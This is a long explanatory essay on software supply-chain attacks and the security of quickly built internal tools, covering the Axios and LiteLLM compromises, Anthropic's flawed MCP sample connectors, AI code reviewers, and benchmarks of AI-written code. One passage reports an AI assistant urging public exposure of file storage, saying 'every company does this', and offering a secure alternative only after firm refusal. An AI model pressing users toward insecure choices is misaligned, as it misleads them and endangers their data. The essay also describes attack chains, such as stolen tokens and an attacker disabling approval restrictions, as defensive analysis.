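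The attackers published the first malicious version of Axios at 00:21 UTC on March 31, 2026. When users reported it on the project's GitHub page about 40 minutes later, the attackers used Saayman's account to delete the reports. At 01:38 another collaborator, known as DigitalBrainJS, pointed out the deletions and contacted npm, and the malicious versions were gone by 03:15. The response was quick, but OpenAI's signing pipeline had already run one of them. Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat* attributes the attack to the North Korean group UNC1069 and puts the library's downloads at over 300 million a week.

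DigitalBrainJS is a good argument for having a second maintainer, since an attacker who holds the only account can go on deleting warnings for much longer. But Axios shows that a second maintainer doesn't protect users if one account is enough to publish a release. Extra maintainers can even add risk. If an attacker has a 2% chance of taking over any given maintainer's account in a year, and three people can each publish alone, the chance of at least one takeover is $1-0.98^3$, or about 5.9%. The chance of a malicious release is much lower if two of them must approve it. A company that responds to a low bus factor by giving four colleagues full control of a tool depends less on the owner, but it also gives attackers four more accounts to target.

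### A flaw that stayed in the code

An honest, active and well-rested maintainer can still make a mistake that nobody catches. Anthropic published a set of sample connectors for its Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside data and tools. One of them let a model use SQLite, a small database program. Anthropic archived that connector on May 29, 2025, ending updates to it.

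On June 11, the security company Trend Micro privately told Anthropic that the connector contained a serious flaw. *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* explains that the connector put users' text straight into database commands, which let malicious users add their own commands. Standard security guidance has listed the fix first for over a decade. Anthropic replied that the code was an archived demo and that the flaw was "out of scope". Trend Micro says people had already copied the code more than 5,000 times and no fix was planned.

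The figure of 5,000 probably overstates how many people used this connector. PyPI's *A simple SQLite MCP server* lists its release as coming from a repository shared by Anthropic's sample connectors, so anyone who copied the repository for another connector got this one too. Glama's *MCP-Brave-Search* reproduces the archive's notice, which lists 14 connectors and says that none of them has security guarantees. Anthropic had also labelled the code as an example that wasn't meant for real use. The label is a fair defence of Anthropic, but it does little to protect a company whose engineer copied the code into an internal tool and never looked at the label again.

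A second reader who knew databases would very likely have noticed the SQLite flaw. Trend Micro doesn't say whether anyone checked the connector before its release, but the case shows that a basic mistake can remain in an AI developer's published code until an outsider finds it.

The connector for Postgres, another database, had a related flaw with a better-documented history. According to Datadog's *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025), Anthropic released the connector on November 19, 2024, and a researcher reported the flaw eight days later. An engineer at Datadog, a monitoring and security company, found the same flaw independently and sent Anthropic a patch on April 1. On April 9, the engineer sent the patch to Zed Industries, which had its own copy of the connector, and Zed released a fixed version the same day. Anthropic fixed its code on May 29, six months after the first report, and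 archived the connector that day without publishing a corrected package. In August, people were still downloading the flawed package about 21,000 times a week.

The Postgres connector had at least two attentive readers, but it seems to have lacked an owner whose job was to act on what they found. A second reader helps little if nobody maintains the tool. In-house tools are worse off in one respect, because outside researchers can't report flaws in a dashboard that only staff can see. That restricted access also makes the flaws harder for attackers to find.

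### What human reviewers catch, and how much they can read

In most software companies, a second engineer reads a proposed change before it goes into the shared code. According to earlier research summarised in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), this review finds defects, spreads knowledge of the code, keeps its quality consistent, and gives somebody besides the author a chance to reject the change. Because review spreads knowledge, a colleague who has read Ana's changes for six months could probably take over her tool, even though Avelino's formula does not count reviewing.

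The code inspections that Panko collected showed that even unhurried reviewers miss a lot, and reviewers now have less time for each change. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that code output per engineer at the company tripled in a year. An engineer who used to spend five hours a week reading colleagues' changes would need fifteen to read the new volume as carefully. Anthropic says that review became a bottleneck and that customers describe the same problem, with many changes getting "skims rather than deep reads".

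Before the company introduced an automated reviewer, 16% of its pull requests received substantive comments. The rest may still have been read, since a good change may need no comment. With the automated reviewer, the share rose to 54%, and the company's engineers mark fewer than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. If those findings are mostly real, human reviewers had been letting many problems through.

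Anthropic sells this automated reviewer, and a busy engineer may ignore a wrong comment without marking it, so the true error rate is probably above 1%. The most persuasive evidence in the announcement is a single example, a one-line change to an important service that looked like the sort of change colleagues approve at a glance. The reviewer warned that it would break the service's login system, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have noticed.

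### Whether an AI counts as a second reader

An automated reviewer now checks nearly every pull request at Anthropic and every one at OpenAI. If that counts as a second reader, any tool whose changes go through pull requests has one, even if it has only one maintainer.

OpenAI has published more about how its reviewer makes decisions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they deliberately let it miss some bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a noisy tool. They want its findings to make this sum as large as possible:

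$$pS - V - (1-p)W$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the finding is right, $S$ is what catching a real bug saves, $V$ is the effort of having a person check the comment, and $W$ is the damage from a false alarm. Suppose that missing a real bug wastes an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. Reporting a finding that is 50% likely to be right then saves an average of $30-10-10=10$ minutes, so the reviewer should mention it. At 20% the result is $12-10-16=-14$, so the reviewer should leave it out. That is sensible for ordinary bugs. But a possible security hole is often worth reporting even at 20%, and the formula gives that answer only if $S$ is set high enough. If it isn't, a review without comments can mean that the reviewer found a possible hole and did not report it.

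The reviewer and the coding agent also use the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on bugs that people had already identified in OpenAI's code, and it found them consistently more often in code written by humans than in code written by Codex. The gap was smaller in everyday use, where authors changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written pull requests and 46% of its comments on Codex-generated ones. Trębacz and colleagues concluded that the reviewer remained similarly effective on both. But neither measurement can include bugs that both the model and people have missed, which are the bugs a shared blind spot would produce.

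*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes earlier research in which mistakes in AI-written checks were tightly clustered, while human mistakes varied widely. None of the papers it discusses directly tested the simple setup of one model writing and another reviewing, though two experiments from later in 2026 come close.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ten of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the same model found 64 of the errors (42.7%). One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%), and both missed the other 65.

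The two models clearly found, and missed, more of the same errors than chance would predict. In this comparison, Claude working alone found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their successes were unrelated, they would have had about $56\times64/150\approx24$ in common and found about 96 between them. They had 35 in common. Some errors are easier for any reader to spot, which would explain part of the overlap.

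Song's study has serious limits. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the pair's advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from using two different models. On the ten pieces of code, Claude scored slightly better than GPT-5.4 at checking Claude's work. A program decided which findings matched the planted errors, and Song didn't check its decisions by hand.

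Xiang and colleagues tested only code, using 116 competition problems. GPT-5.5 solved 71.6% of them alone and 89.7% when Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed and corrected its programs. Claude solved 91.4% alone but 82.8% after corrections by GPT-5.5, which fixed three programs and broke thirteen. When each model reviewed its own work, GPT-5.5 improved to 84.5% and Claude's score did not change.

These results suggest that the reviewer's ability matters at least as much as its independence. But they measure only whether a program gives right answers, and a program can do that and still leak a password. The reviewers also couldn't run the code, whereas Trębacz and colleagues found that a reviewer did better when it could run code and see the whole repository. Both companies have released stronger models since.

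AI reviewers do far better in some other tests. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a study in which twelve current models judged pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. Eleven missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they also rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. A model that rejects 59% of correct designs will catch most faulty ones without much skill, so its low miss rate means little. The low miss rates are impressive for the models that rejected few correct designs. Judging one design is also easier than finding five separate errors in a document, which may explain much of the difference from Song's results.

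Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judge their own code more leniently in the conversation where they wrote it than in a fresh one, but Song compared the two and found no significant difference. An engineer who builds a dashboard and then asks "is this secure?" in the same conversation risks getting a more lenient review. She can avoid that risk by opening a new conversation.

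An AI reviewer works as a second reader for finding mistakes, and is probably better than a colleague who skims, but it doesn't make up for having only one maintainer. Anthropic's reviewer can't approve changes, which only a human can do, and someone who has hijacked the owner's account can ignore its comments. It also can't take over as the tool's maintainer. A coding agent could help a stranger understand and repair an abandoned dashboard in about an hour, which makes losing the author less serious than it was in 2016. But someone still has to know the dashboard exists and have the authority to change it or switch it off.

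Tools that never go through a pull request may not get even an AI review. Cost isn't much of an excuse, since Anthropic charges customers an average of $15–25 per review, far less than a break-in would cost. Human review is scarcer. According to SonarQube TV's summary of a talk by an OpenAI employee, code that OpenAI ships to users' devices or the web gets both Codex and human review. Internal dashboards aren't shipped, so this practice may not cover them.

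### Well-staffed victims and unattractive targets

Having many maintainers and reviewers is not enough to keep a project safe, even at organisations that employ security staff. Datadog says that the Axios attack affected several components Datadog maintains, and that another campaign in March 2026, probably separate, hit the security scanner Trivy and the security company Checkmarx, among others. The TanStack compromise is another example, and it reached two OpenAI employees.

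XZ Utils and Axios are weaker evidence against single maintainers than they seem. If 96.5% of all public projects depend on one person, most victims would too, even if attackers chose projects at random. Showing that a single maintainer raises the risk would require comparing the number of break-ins at similarly popular projects with one maintainer and with several. Neither case provides that comparison, and attackers' preference for popular projects makes a fair one harder.

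Having few users is also a reason to think that small internal tools are fairly safe from this kind of attack. Attackers spent two weeks deceiving Saayman and more than two years deceiving Collin because each controlled software that runs on an enormous number of machines. An attacker would have little reason to spend two years befriending the owner of a dashboard with twelve users. An attacker might well spend two weeks on an employee of an AI developer, but the aim would be to reach everything her account can open, with the dashboard only a minor part of that.

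The argument is weaker for untargeted attacks, such as malware in a popular package that the dashboard happens to install. A small tool also has few people who might notice an attack. The dashboard's dozen users only look at the charts, whereas XZ Utils had so many users that one was curious enough to track down its backdoor.

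## Flaws and exposed secrets in quickly generated code

A second reader is worth having only if the code contains mistakes an attacker could use. The third premise is that quickly made, unread code contains more of these mistakes, and more exposed secrets, than code somebody has checked. Researchers have been testing the security of AI-written code since 2021 and have mostly found it poor.

### Why a working demo proves so little

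People judge a new tool by whether it does what they asked, but security depends mostly on what it prevents. The recruiter's page of waiting candidates could have four common faults and still show the right names.

If the candidate page never checks who is asking, the recruiter won't notice, because she is allowed to see the candidates, but anyone else who finds the address can see them too. People made this mistake long before coding agents existed. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes a 2018 flaw in Home Assistant, a program that controls household devices. Its error log, which could contain sensitive data, was at an address that bypassed the login, so anyone on the network could read it.

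The developer may also have left a secret in the code. A token pasted into the program works as well as one in a secure store, but anyone who can read the code can use it. Deleting the line later still leaves the token exposed, because the project's saved history keeps the old version.

Over-broad permissions are hard to notice because they prevent errors that would reveal what a tool is allowed to do. If a tool's token can only read a hiring system, its builder will get an error the first time she adds a button that changes data there. She won't get that error if the token can also edit and delete.

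A program handles input unsafely when it treats text from outside as instructions, as Anthropic's SQLite connector did. Demos don't include hostile input, and an AI's own tests may not either, so both can miss the problem. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, had the Chinese model Kimi K3 rebuild part of a program that imports files. The model wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug involving damaged files. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests. The function it chose for reading uploads let a file's contents determine which code to load. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol both used a safe alternative.

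### A marketing prototype at Thoughtworks

Two of these faults turned up in a tool at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, according to *The VibeSec Reckoning* (Koul, Moss and colleagues, 2026). Someone in the marketing department had used Gemini, Replit and Claude to build a prototype that assembles videos in the company's style. Thoughtworks wanted to offer it to 10,000 employees, so it asked a team of AI engineers to scale it up.

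The engineers stopped work twice. The AI recommended opening the tool's file storage to the public, which could have exposed unreleased brand material and audience data. When they objected, it replied that every company does this, and it offered a secure alternative only after they firmly refused. Later, before running the code, they found that the program's account had a role that let it create access tokens for databases and other systems it didn't need. An attacker who took over that account could have moved through the company's whole cloud workspace.

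Both faults were in settings, like the mistake behind the Claude Code leak, and they came to light only because the company wanted to expand the tool. If only a few people in marketing had kept using it, someone with security experience might never have asked about the storage. The engineers gave the AI written security rules, backed them with automated checks, and released the tool to 150 users at a hackathon. The account covers two near misses at one company and doesn't count the other prototypes its staff had built. Koul and colleagues also repeat a security vendor's claim that AI-generated code causes a fifth of enterprise breaches, without explaining how the vendor counted.

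### What the benchmarks found

The best-known early study tested GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that completes code as a programmer types. According to Wu and colleagues, Hammond Pearce and others found in 2021 that about 40% of its completions in security-relevant situations were vulnerable. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but believed it was more secure. The assistants in that study were far weaker than today's agents.

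Current benchmarks run two sets of hidden tests, one for whether the code works and one for whether it resists attack.

In BaxBench, a model writes the server side of a web application from scratch. The 392 tasks cover 28 applications, each in 14 combinations of programming language and framework. A program checks that the application works and then attacks it with real exploits.

Wu and colleagues built LSCBench, a set of 450 coding tasks, from 150 vulnerabilities in real software. Each vulnerability is the basis for three tasks, which ask an agent to fill in a function, write whole files, or rebuild a larger part of the project. The task instructions never mention security.

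The Agent Security League, run by the security company Endor Labs, works in a similar way. According to Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, the league has 200 tasks from 108 open-source Python projects. Agents are told to follow good security practice, but they aren't told that the code once had a flaw.

| Benchmark | Model | Security instruction | Code works | Works and is secure |
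|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | Claude Opus 4.5 | none | 86.2% | 56.1% |
| BaxBench | Claude Opus 4.5 | general reminder | 84.7% | 66.1% |
| LSCBench | GPT-5.6-Sol | none | 89.1% | 24.7% |
| LSCBench | GPT-5.6-Sol | one-sentence reminder | 87.6% | 46.2% |
| Agent Security League | Claude Opus 5 | general reminder | 73.7% | 32.4% |
| Agent Security League | Claude Fable 5.1 | general reminder | 87.2% | 37.4% |

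Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on LSCBench without a reminder, at 25.1%. On another test, 80 tasks from the security company Veracode, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote secure code 70% of the time, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *OpenAI AI models lead secure code generation as rivals stagnate* (2025). The scores depend so much on the choice of tasks that no single percentage describes how secure AI-written code is.

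Every task in LSCBench comes from a place where the original software had a vulnerability, so the original developers, most of whom were presumably human, would have scored zero. Wu and colleagues also deliberately picked difficult cases for most of the tasks. A score of 25% therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of AI-written code is vulnerable.

BaxBench probably gives a better idea of how an ordinary new application would do, because its tasks don't come from past failures. Of the applications that Claude Opus 4.5 got working, about 35% failed the security half of the test. The true share with a flaw could well be higher, since BaxBench runs only one to four security tests on each application. But Farinha points out that two of the 28 applications can never count as secure, because their security tests end without a result by design. Opus 4.5 is also about a year old. In Farinha's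 own runs with the newer Claude Opus 4.7, which covered each application in only two frameworks, 30% and 25% of the working applications failed.

The trend toward more secure code is clearer than the current level of security. In Endor Labs' tests of Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 produced working code on 68.7% of tasks in February 2026 and code that was also secure on 8.4%. Fable 5.1 reached 87.2% and 37.4% in September. The secure share of working solutions rose from 12% to 43% in about seven months. Some of the gain could come from models remembering published fixes, since the projects are public. Endor Labs checks for this and removes such answers, and *Recall, not reasoning* lowered some scores after finding cheating that earlier checks had missed. Compagna, who works at Endor Labs, still calls progress slow. The company has an interest in that conclusion because it sells a security product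 for coding agents, and a more than fourfold rise in the share of tasks solved securely doesn't look slow.

### Rules that the agent can't know

LSCBench also shows that the models avoid some faults more often than others. Across all six models, the code was both working and secure in 34% of the tasks about memory errors, such as writing past the end of a list, and in 18% of those about access control. The figure was 2.4% for tasks where a program had to refuse to fetch data from certain addresses, and 0.7% for tasks where it had to withhold information from a user.

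Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether the code itself shows which check is needed. A programmer can see from the code that a list needs a length check, but not that only HR may see the salary column, and the instructions in the study left such rules out. Small internal tools depend more on access rules like this than on memory checks, because most of them exist to show company data to some people and not others.

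Asking models for secure code helps with part of the problem. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities, the share of secure code rose by 15 to 21 percentage points for three of the four models they retested, and the code worked about as often as before. The fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, barely improved. Even with the added sentence, refusing addresses and withholding information remained among the weakest areas.

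Farinha argues that models write some of the code that benchmarks count as insecure because their prompts omit the task's security requirements. When he gave Claude Opus 4.5 a detailed list of security requirements for 28 BaxBench applications, the share of working applications that resisted every attack rose from 65% to 86%. But the number of working applications fell from 26 to 21, so the number that both worked and were secure rose only from 17 to 18. Some of the failures were arguably the benchmark's fault. For example, one application required passwords of at least eight characters, and the test used a five-character one. The sample is small, and Farinha wrote the manual that the requirements came from. His results still fit the reminder experiment, and they suggest that a vague request for a dashboard gets less secure code than the same model could write.

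### Secrets in public commits

GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding exposed secrets, studies code that people publish rather than code that researchers request for benchmarks. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) covers 1.94 billion public GitHub commits from 2025. Of the commits that name Claude Code as a co-author, 3.2% leaked a secret, more than twice the 1.5% average.

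The 1.5% is the average for all public commits, although people often describe it as the rate for human-only commits, and GitGuardian does so in places. Claude Code commits were only 0.4% of the total, so leaving them out would hardly change the average. The average also includes commits made with other AI tools and any AI-written code that people pasted in under their own names.

The gap had also closed by the end of the year. The rate for Claude Code peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 in December, the same as the human rate. GitGuardian connects the fall with the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. A change in who used the tool could also explain some of the fall, because monthly commits with Claude Code grew from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December.

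The yearly figure doesn't fit the monthly ones. More than a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits came in December, when the rate was 1.3%. Even if every other month had matched the August peak, the average for the year would be about 2.6%, below the published 3.2%. GitGuardian may have calculated the yearly and monthly figures differently. The gap in the middle of 2025 was real, but "twice as often" describes the December rate poorly.

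From April, commits made with Claude Code had about twice as many lines as the others, so each had more places to leave a key. Per line, the August gap in leak rates shrinks from 2.4 times to roughly 1.2. According to GitGuardian, 54% of the developers active on GitHub in 2025 had made their first commit that year. If beginners were more likely to use Claude Code, they might have leaked keys at a higher rate whatever tool they used. Starting a new app also involves connecting more keys than correcting a typo in an old one. GitGuardian did not adjust for any of this. Despite its commercial interest, it warns against reading the gap "as a simple tool failure", because a person decides what to publish.

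GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, against 5.6% of public ones, and thinks people take less care when they assume no outsider will look. The two groups aren't really comparable, because the internal repositories presumably belong to GitGuardian's customers, and company projects are probably larger and older than the average public project. Still, nearly a third is a lot, and an attacker who takes over an employee's account may be able to read many of those repositories. GitGuardian also found that 28% of the incidents it recorded in 2025 began entirely outside code, in services like Slack and Jira, where no code reviewer would see them.

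Leaked secrets also tend to keep working. Over 64% of those GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian blames the difficulty of replacing a key that several systems use, since changing it may break something. If a tool's owner has left, there may be nobody who knows what would break.

### Flaws per line, lines, and reach

A lower rate of flaws doesn't always make a company safer. The number of flaws that an attacker can use is roughly

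$$N = L \times f \times a$$

where $L$ is the number of lines of code, $f$ is the number of flaws per line, and $a$ is the share of those flaws that an attacker can reach.

Suppose a company writes a million lines of code a year (again with invented numbers), with one flaw per thousand lines and 5% of the flaws within an attacker's reach. It then has 50 reachable flaws. If agents triple the output and halve the rate of flaws, it has 75, so the company is worse off even though each line is safer. If it also puts its small tools behind a login and the reachable share falls to 2%, it has 30.

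GitGuardian found that newly exposed secrets on public GitHub rose by 34% in 2025, the year AI coding became common. Commits rose by 43%, so there were slightly fewer new secrets per commit, and the total rose because there were more commits. At Anthropic, code output per engineer tripled in a year, so the rate of flaws would have to fall by two thirds to keep the number of flaws per engineer level.

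The benchmarks measure $f$ but not $a$, because the testers attack the code directly. Aitel and Geer (2025), in *AI and Secure Code Generation*, call a flaw a hazard, which becomes a risk only if an attacker can reliably exploit it. Their example is a web server with a serious flaw in code that no outsider's data can reach. Many internal tools are partly protected in this way. A missing access check on a public app, like some that Red Access found, lets in anyone on the internet, while the same fault on a dashboard behind the company login lets in colleagues and anyone who has stolen a colleague's account.

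An attacker who finds a token in a dashboard's code may be able to use it directly on the system behind the dashboard, without opening the dashboard. For most internal tools, this makes a secret in the code worse than the flaws that benchmarks usually test.

### Schneier's case for instant software

In his April 2026 blog essay *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the security expert Bruce Schneier imagines that people will often have an AI write a program for one purpose and delete it afterwards. He is optimistic about the security of such software and gives several reasons why attackers would find its flaws hard to exploit.

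An attacker generally can't get a copy of a program made for one team, and so has no code to study. If the owner soon deletes the program, its flaws disappear too. Variety among tools also makes attacks more work, because an attacker can use a flaw in one team's dashboard only on that dashboard.

Schneier also thinks that AI tools for finding flaws are worth more to defenders than to attackers. A defender can close a flaw for good by repairing it, while an attacker has to find and exploit it before anyone does. If AI agents check new software as they write it, few easily found flaws will be left. Defenders can also share what they learn. At his most optimistic, Schneier imagines a network in which agents constantly scan and repair every program.

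Schneier calls this speculation and lists its weak points. He thinks today's instant software is "generally filled with vulnerabilities", partly because people who vibe code don't understand security. He expects much of it to stay on networks for a long time, and attackers can download and study any that people put in shared libraries. He is also less confident that AI can repair flaws as easily as it finds them.

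The hypothetical dashboard is a good test of the argument. Nobody has deleted it in the two years since its author moved to another team, so a short life doesn't limit its risk.

The dashboard's code is still hidden from strangers, which is an advantage. But the malware in the TanStack attack searched the repositories that two OpenAI employees could open. An attacker with such access could read the dashboard's code and ask a model to look for flaws in it. The attacker wouldn't need a restricted model. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) compares GPT-5.5, which anyone can use, with Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted.

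Differences between tools give less protection than they seem to. The dashboard's code is unique, but it relies on packages that other programs also use, and programs that look different can share a mistake. Wu and colleagues found that some models, Claude Fable 5 most of all, often reproduced well-known code from memory, including its old vulnerabilities. In 56% of their tasks, none of the six models wrote code that was both working and secure, compared with the roughly 24% expected if the models' successes had been unrelated. The tasks were hard and some were much harder than others, which explains at least part of the overlap, but an attacker could still learn which mistakes to expect from AI-written tools.

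Schneier's case is strongest on scanning, and AI developers are better placed than anyone to do it because they have the best models and plenty of computing power. At the speed of Deng and colleagues' audit, checking 500 small tools would take about 320 hours of computing. Someone would then have to act on the results. Robert Haynes of Endor Labs, in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (2026), puts the cost of a verified secure fix from Fable 5.1 at about $10. He estimates that the same test run created about $7,800 of human review, because nobody could tell which fixes were secure without reading all of them. Haynes's company would like to sell a solution to that problem, but the problem is real for a dashboard with no owner, since no particular person has a reason to read its fix or notice if the fix breaks the dashboard.

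Schneier expects attackers who run out of software flaws to turn to deceiving people and stealing logins. Scanning the dashboard's code and fixing every flaw would not affect the token its author set up two years earlier, which may still be able to stop training runs.

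## Attacks through dependencies and build pipelines

The fourth premise is that attackers do find and use forgotten tokens, and that they also get in through dependencies and build pipelines. The best-documented cases from 2026 involve LiteLLM, a program that lets other software reach more than a hundred AI models through one interface. Attackers published malicious versions of it in March and again in October, and the October attack began with a leaked key to an internal tool for running AI agents. In May, attackers also published malicious versions of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building web pages, on the npm registry.

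### What one install brings in

When a coding agent adds a charting package to the engineer's dashboard, the installer also adds the packages it depends on, the packages those depend on, and so on. If she asks for five packages, each of which needs six others, and each of those needs four more, she can end up with 5 + 30 + 120 = 155 packages. The real total would usually be lower, because packages share dependencies. Strangers chose all but the first five, and an attacker might take over any of the packages they chose.

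Malicious code in an installed package can run even if the dashboard never uses that package. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the October version for Microsoft, found that the malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for a program that never used LiteLLM. An engineer who installed that version to try something out and forgot about it would have triggered the malware again the next time she ran any Python script.

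Many people who had LiteLLM on their systems in March had not installed it directly. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warned that agent frameworks, and connectors between models and other tools, could have installed it as an indirect dependency.

LiteLLM also attracts attackers because of the API keys it stores. A company can run it as a shared server, or gateway, that keeps the company's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and other providers in one database. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch community's forum, explains that a break-in on that server exposes the keys to every account it uses.

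### Pinned and floating versions

A program can specify the version of a dependency in two ways. A *pinned* version is exact, such as LiteLLM 1.82.6, and the installer fetches that one every time. A *floating* version is a rule, such as "the newest" or "1.80 or later", and the installer fetches whatever fits the rule that day. People who build tools quickly tend to let versions float, so they get fixes automatically but also get malicious releases just as promptly.

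Pinning her five chosen packages would protect the engineer only partly, because the versions of the other 150 could still change. She would need a *lockfile*, a record of the exact version of every package installed. Many installers can write one automatically.

A pin also has to refer to something nobody can change later. On GitHub, a project's owner can move a label such as "v2" from one version of the code to another, so a program that depends on "v2" can receive different code later. A *hash* avoids this problem. It is a short fingerprint calculated from the code itself, so altered code has a different fingerprint and fails the check.

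How much a floating version matters depends on how often a tool installs its packages afresh. If a tool does so $\lambda$ times a day, at random moments, and a malicious version stays available for $t$ days, the chance of fetching it at least once is

$$1-e^{-\lambda t}$$

The October version of LiteLLM was on PyPI for 104 minutes. A build pipeline that starts from a clean machine 30 times a day would have had an 89% chance of fetching it, compared with about 0.2% for a finished dashboard rebuilt once a month.

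So neglect gives a small tool some protection against poisoned releases. An abandoned dashboard keeps running its old packages, along with their unrepaired flaws. The tool is exposed to a bad release when somebody builds it or a pipeline rebuilds it. A company whose staff make 30 new tools a day, each with floating dependency versions, is about as likely to install a bad release somewhere as the busy pipeline is.

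### Why a build pipeline is a rich target

An attacker who controls the build pipeline of a popular package can run code on the computer of everyone who installs the next version, whereas taking over one employee's account usually lets an attacker read what that employee can read. The pipeline holds the secrets for publishing and signing, and it runs unattended, often on a machine that is deleted when the job ends.

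The third-party programs that pipelines use to test, package and scan code are dependencies too. Unless engineers separate the steps, each program can read the secrets that the others need. That is how the malicious version of Axios came to run where it could read OpenAI's signing certificate. Security scanners deserve particular care because they have to read a great deal to do their job, so a malicious one can read the same material without looking suspicious.

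### March: a scanner in LiteLLM's pipeline

LiteLLM's pipeline used Trivy, Aqua Security's free scanner for known flaws. According to the security firm Integrity360 (2026), the compromise began in late February 2026, when a bot exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's own repository and stole a privileged token. A criminal group known as TeamPCP still had some access on March 19 and used it to publish a version of the scanner that stole credentials.

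According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), the group also redirected 75 of the 76 version labels on the component that runs Trivy inside GitHub pipelines, so a project that had chosen an old, trusted version by its label would still have received the malicious code. LiteLLM hadn't specified a version at all, and Integrity360 reports that the scanner took the token LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) notes that PyPI's advisory gives the same cause, so LiteLLM is not the only source for this explanation.

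Five days later, on March 24, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI, apparently bypassing the project's pipeline completely. LiteLLM found that its source code on GitHub hadn't changed, so a second reviewer would not have caught the attack by reading it. The malware searched for passwords, cloud keys and similar secrets, and sent them to the attackers.

A mistake in the malware exposed the attack. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how a user named McMahon saw his computer run out of memory shortly after he started Python, traced the problem to the newly installed package, and published his findings. Trend Micro thinks nobody would have noticed if the attackers had written better code. That is probably too strong, since security companies also watch new releases, but the public record includes only attacks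 that somebody noticed.

PyPI blocked the two versions, and LiteLLM stopped all releases, replaced its maintainers' credentials and brought in Google's Mandiant team to investigate. By March 30, the company had released a clean version through a rebuilt pipeline with more separation between its steps. Customers who ran its official Docker image, a package containing the program and everything it needs to run, were not affected because LiteLLM built that image with pinned versions.

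### How long the March versions were available, and to how many

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, while Wiz says they were available for nearly three hours, from about 8:30 to 11:25. The two roughly agree on the end time but not the start. LiteLLM's start time is more likely to be right, because it is exact to the minute and the company repeated it after working with PyPI on the clean-up, whereas Wiz gave an approximate time in an early report. For the pipeline that installs afresh 30 times a day, the chance of infection is 57% over the shorter period and 97% over the longer one. A company checking its own records should still cover the longer period, as the search scripts on LiteLLM's page do by starting at 8:00.

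The figures for scale measure different things:

- Wiz found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments in its data. That is how many could have been at risk, and any of them with an older, pinned version was safe.
- SuperAlign gives 47,000 downloads. One busy pipeline can account for dozens of those, and other downloads come from services that merely copy or scan packages.
- Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reports that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of pipelines.

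The last figure is hard to reconcile with 47,000 downloads, since a pipeline has to fetch the package, or an image that contains it, to run it. It may count every pipeline that the stolen credentials could open. The safest summary is that the versions were available for about 40 minutes, that machines downloaded them about 47,000 times, and that thousands of organisations could have had credentials exposed. It is unknown how many of those organisations suffered further harm.

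### October: a key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM published a detailed account of the second attack two days later. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) explains that on May 27 a configuration file containing a master key was added to one of the company's public repositories. The key gave access to the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool the company used to run AI agents.

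Staff noticed quickly and overwrote the file. They listed the exposed keys as needing to be revoked, but nobody revoked the master key, so it still worked for anyone who had copied it.

The agents on the platform needed a token to propose code changes to repositories on GitHub. The token they used belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no limits on what it could do. A separate account that could only propose changes would have been enough.

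On October 10, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took the owner's token, with which the attacker could control every repository the company had. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that by about 10:12 that evening (UTC) the attacker was also collecting the tokens of two engineers with maintainer privileges, and within minutes deleted the records showing how this was done. Jensen and Wang found that the attacker also took tokens for several other internal systems and searched mainly for keys to AI models.

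Nothing visible to LiteLLM's users happened for eleven days. On the morning of October 21, the attacker tried to change the release pipeline to build from a malicious copy of the code. The attacker first sought approval in the normal way but failed, because LiteLLM tightly restricted who could approve changes to that repository. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off the restriction.

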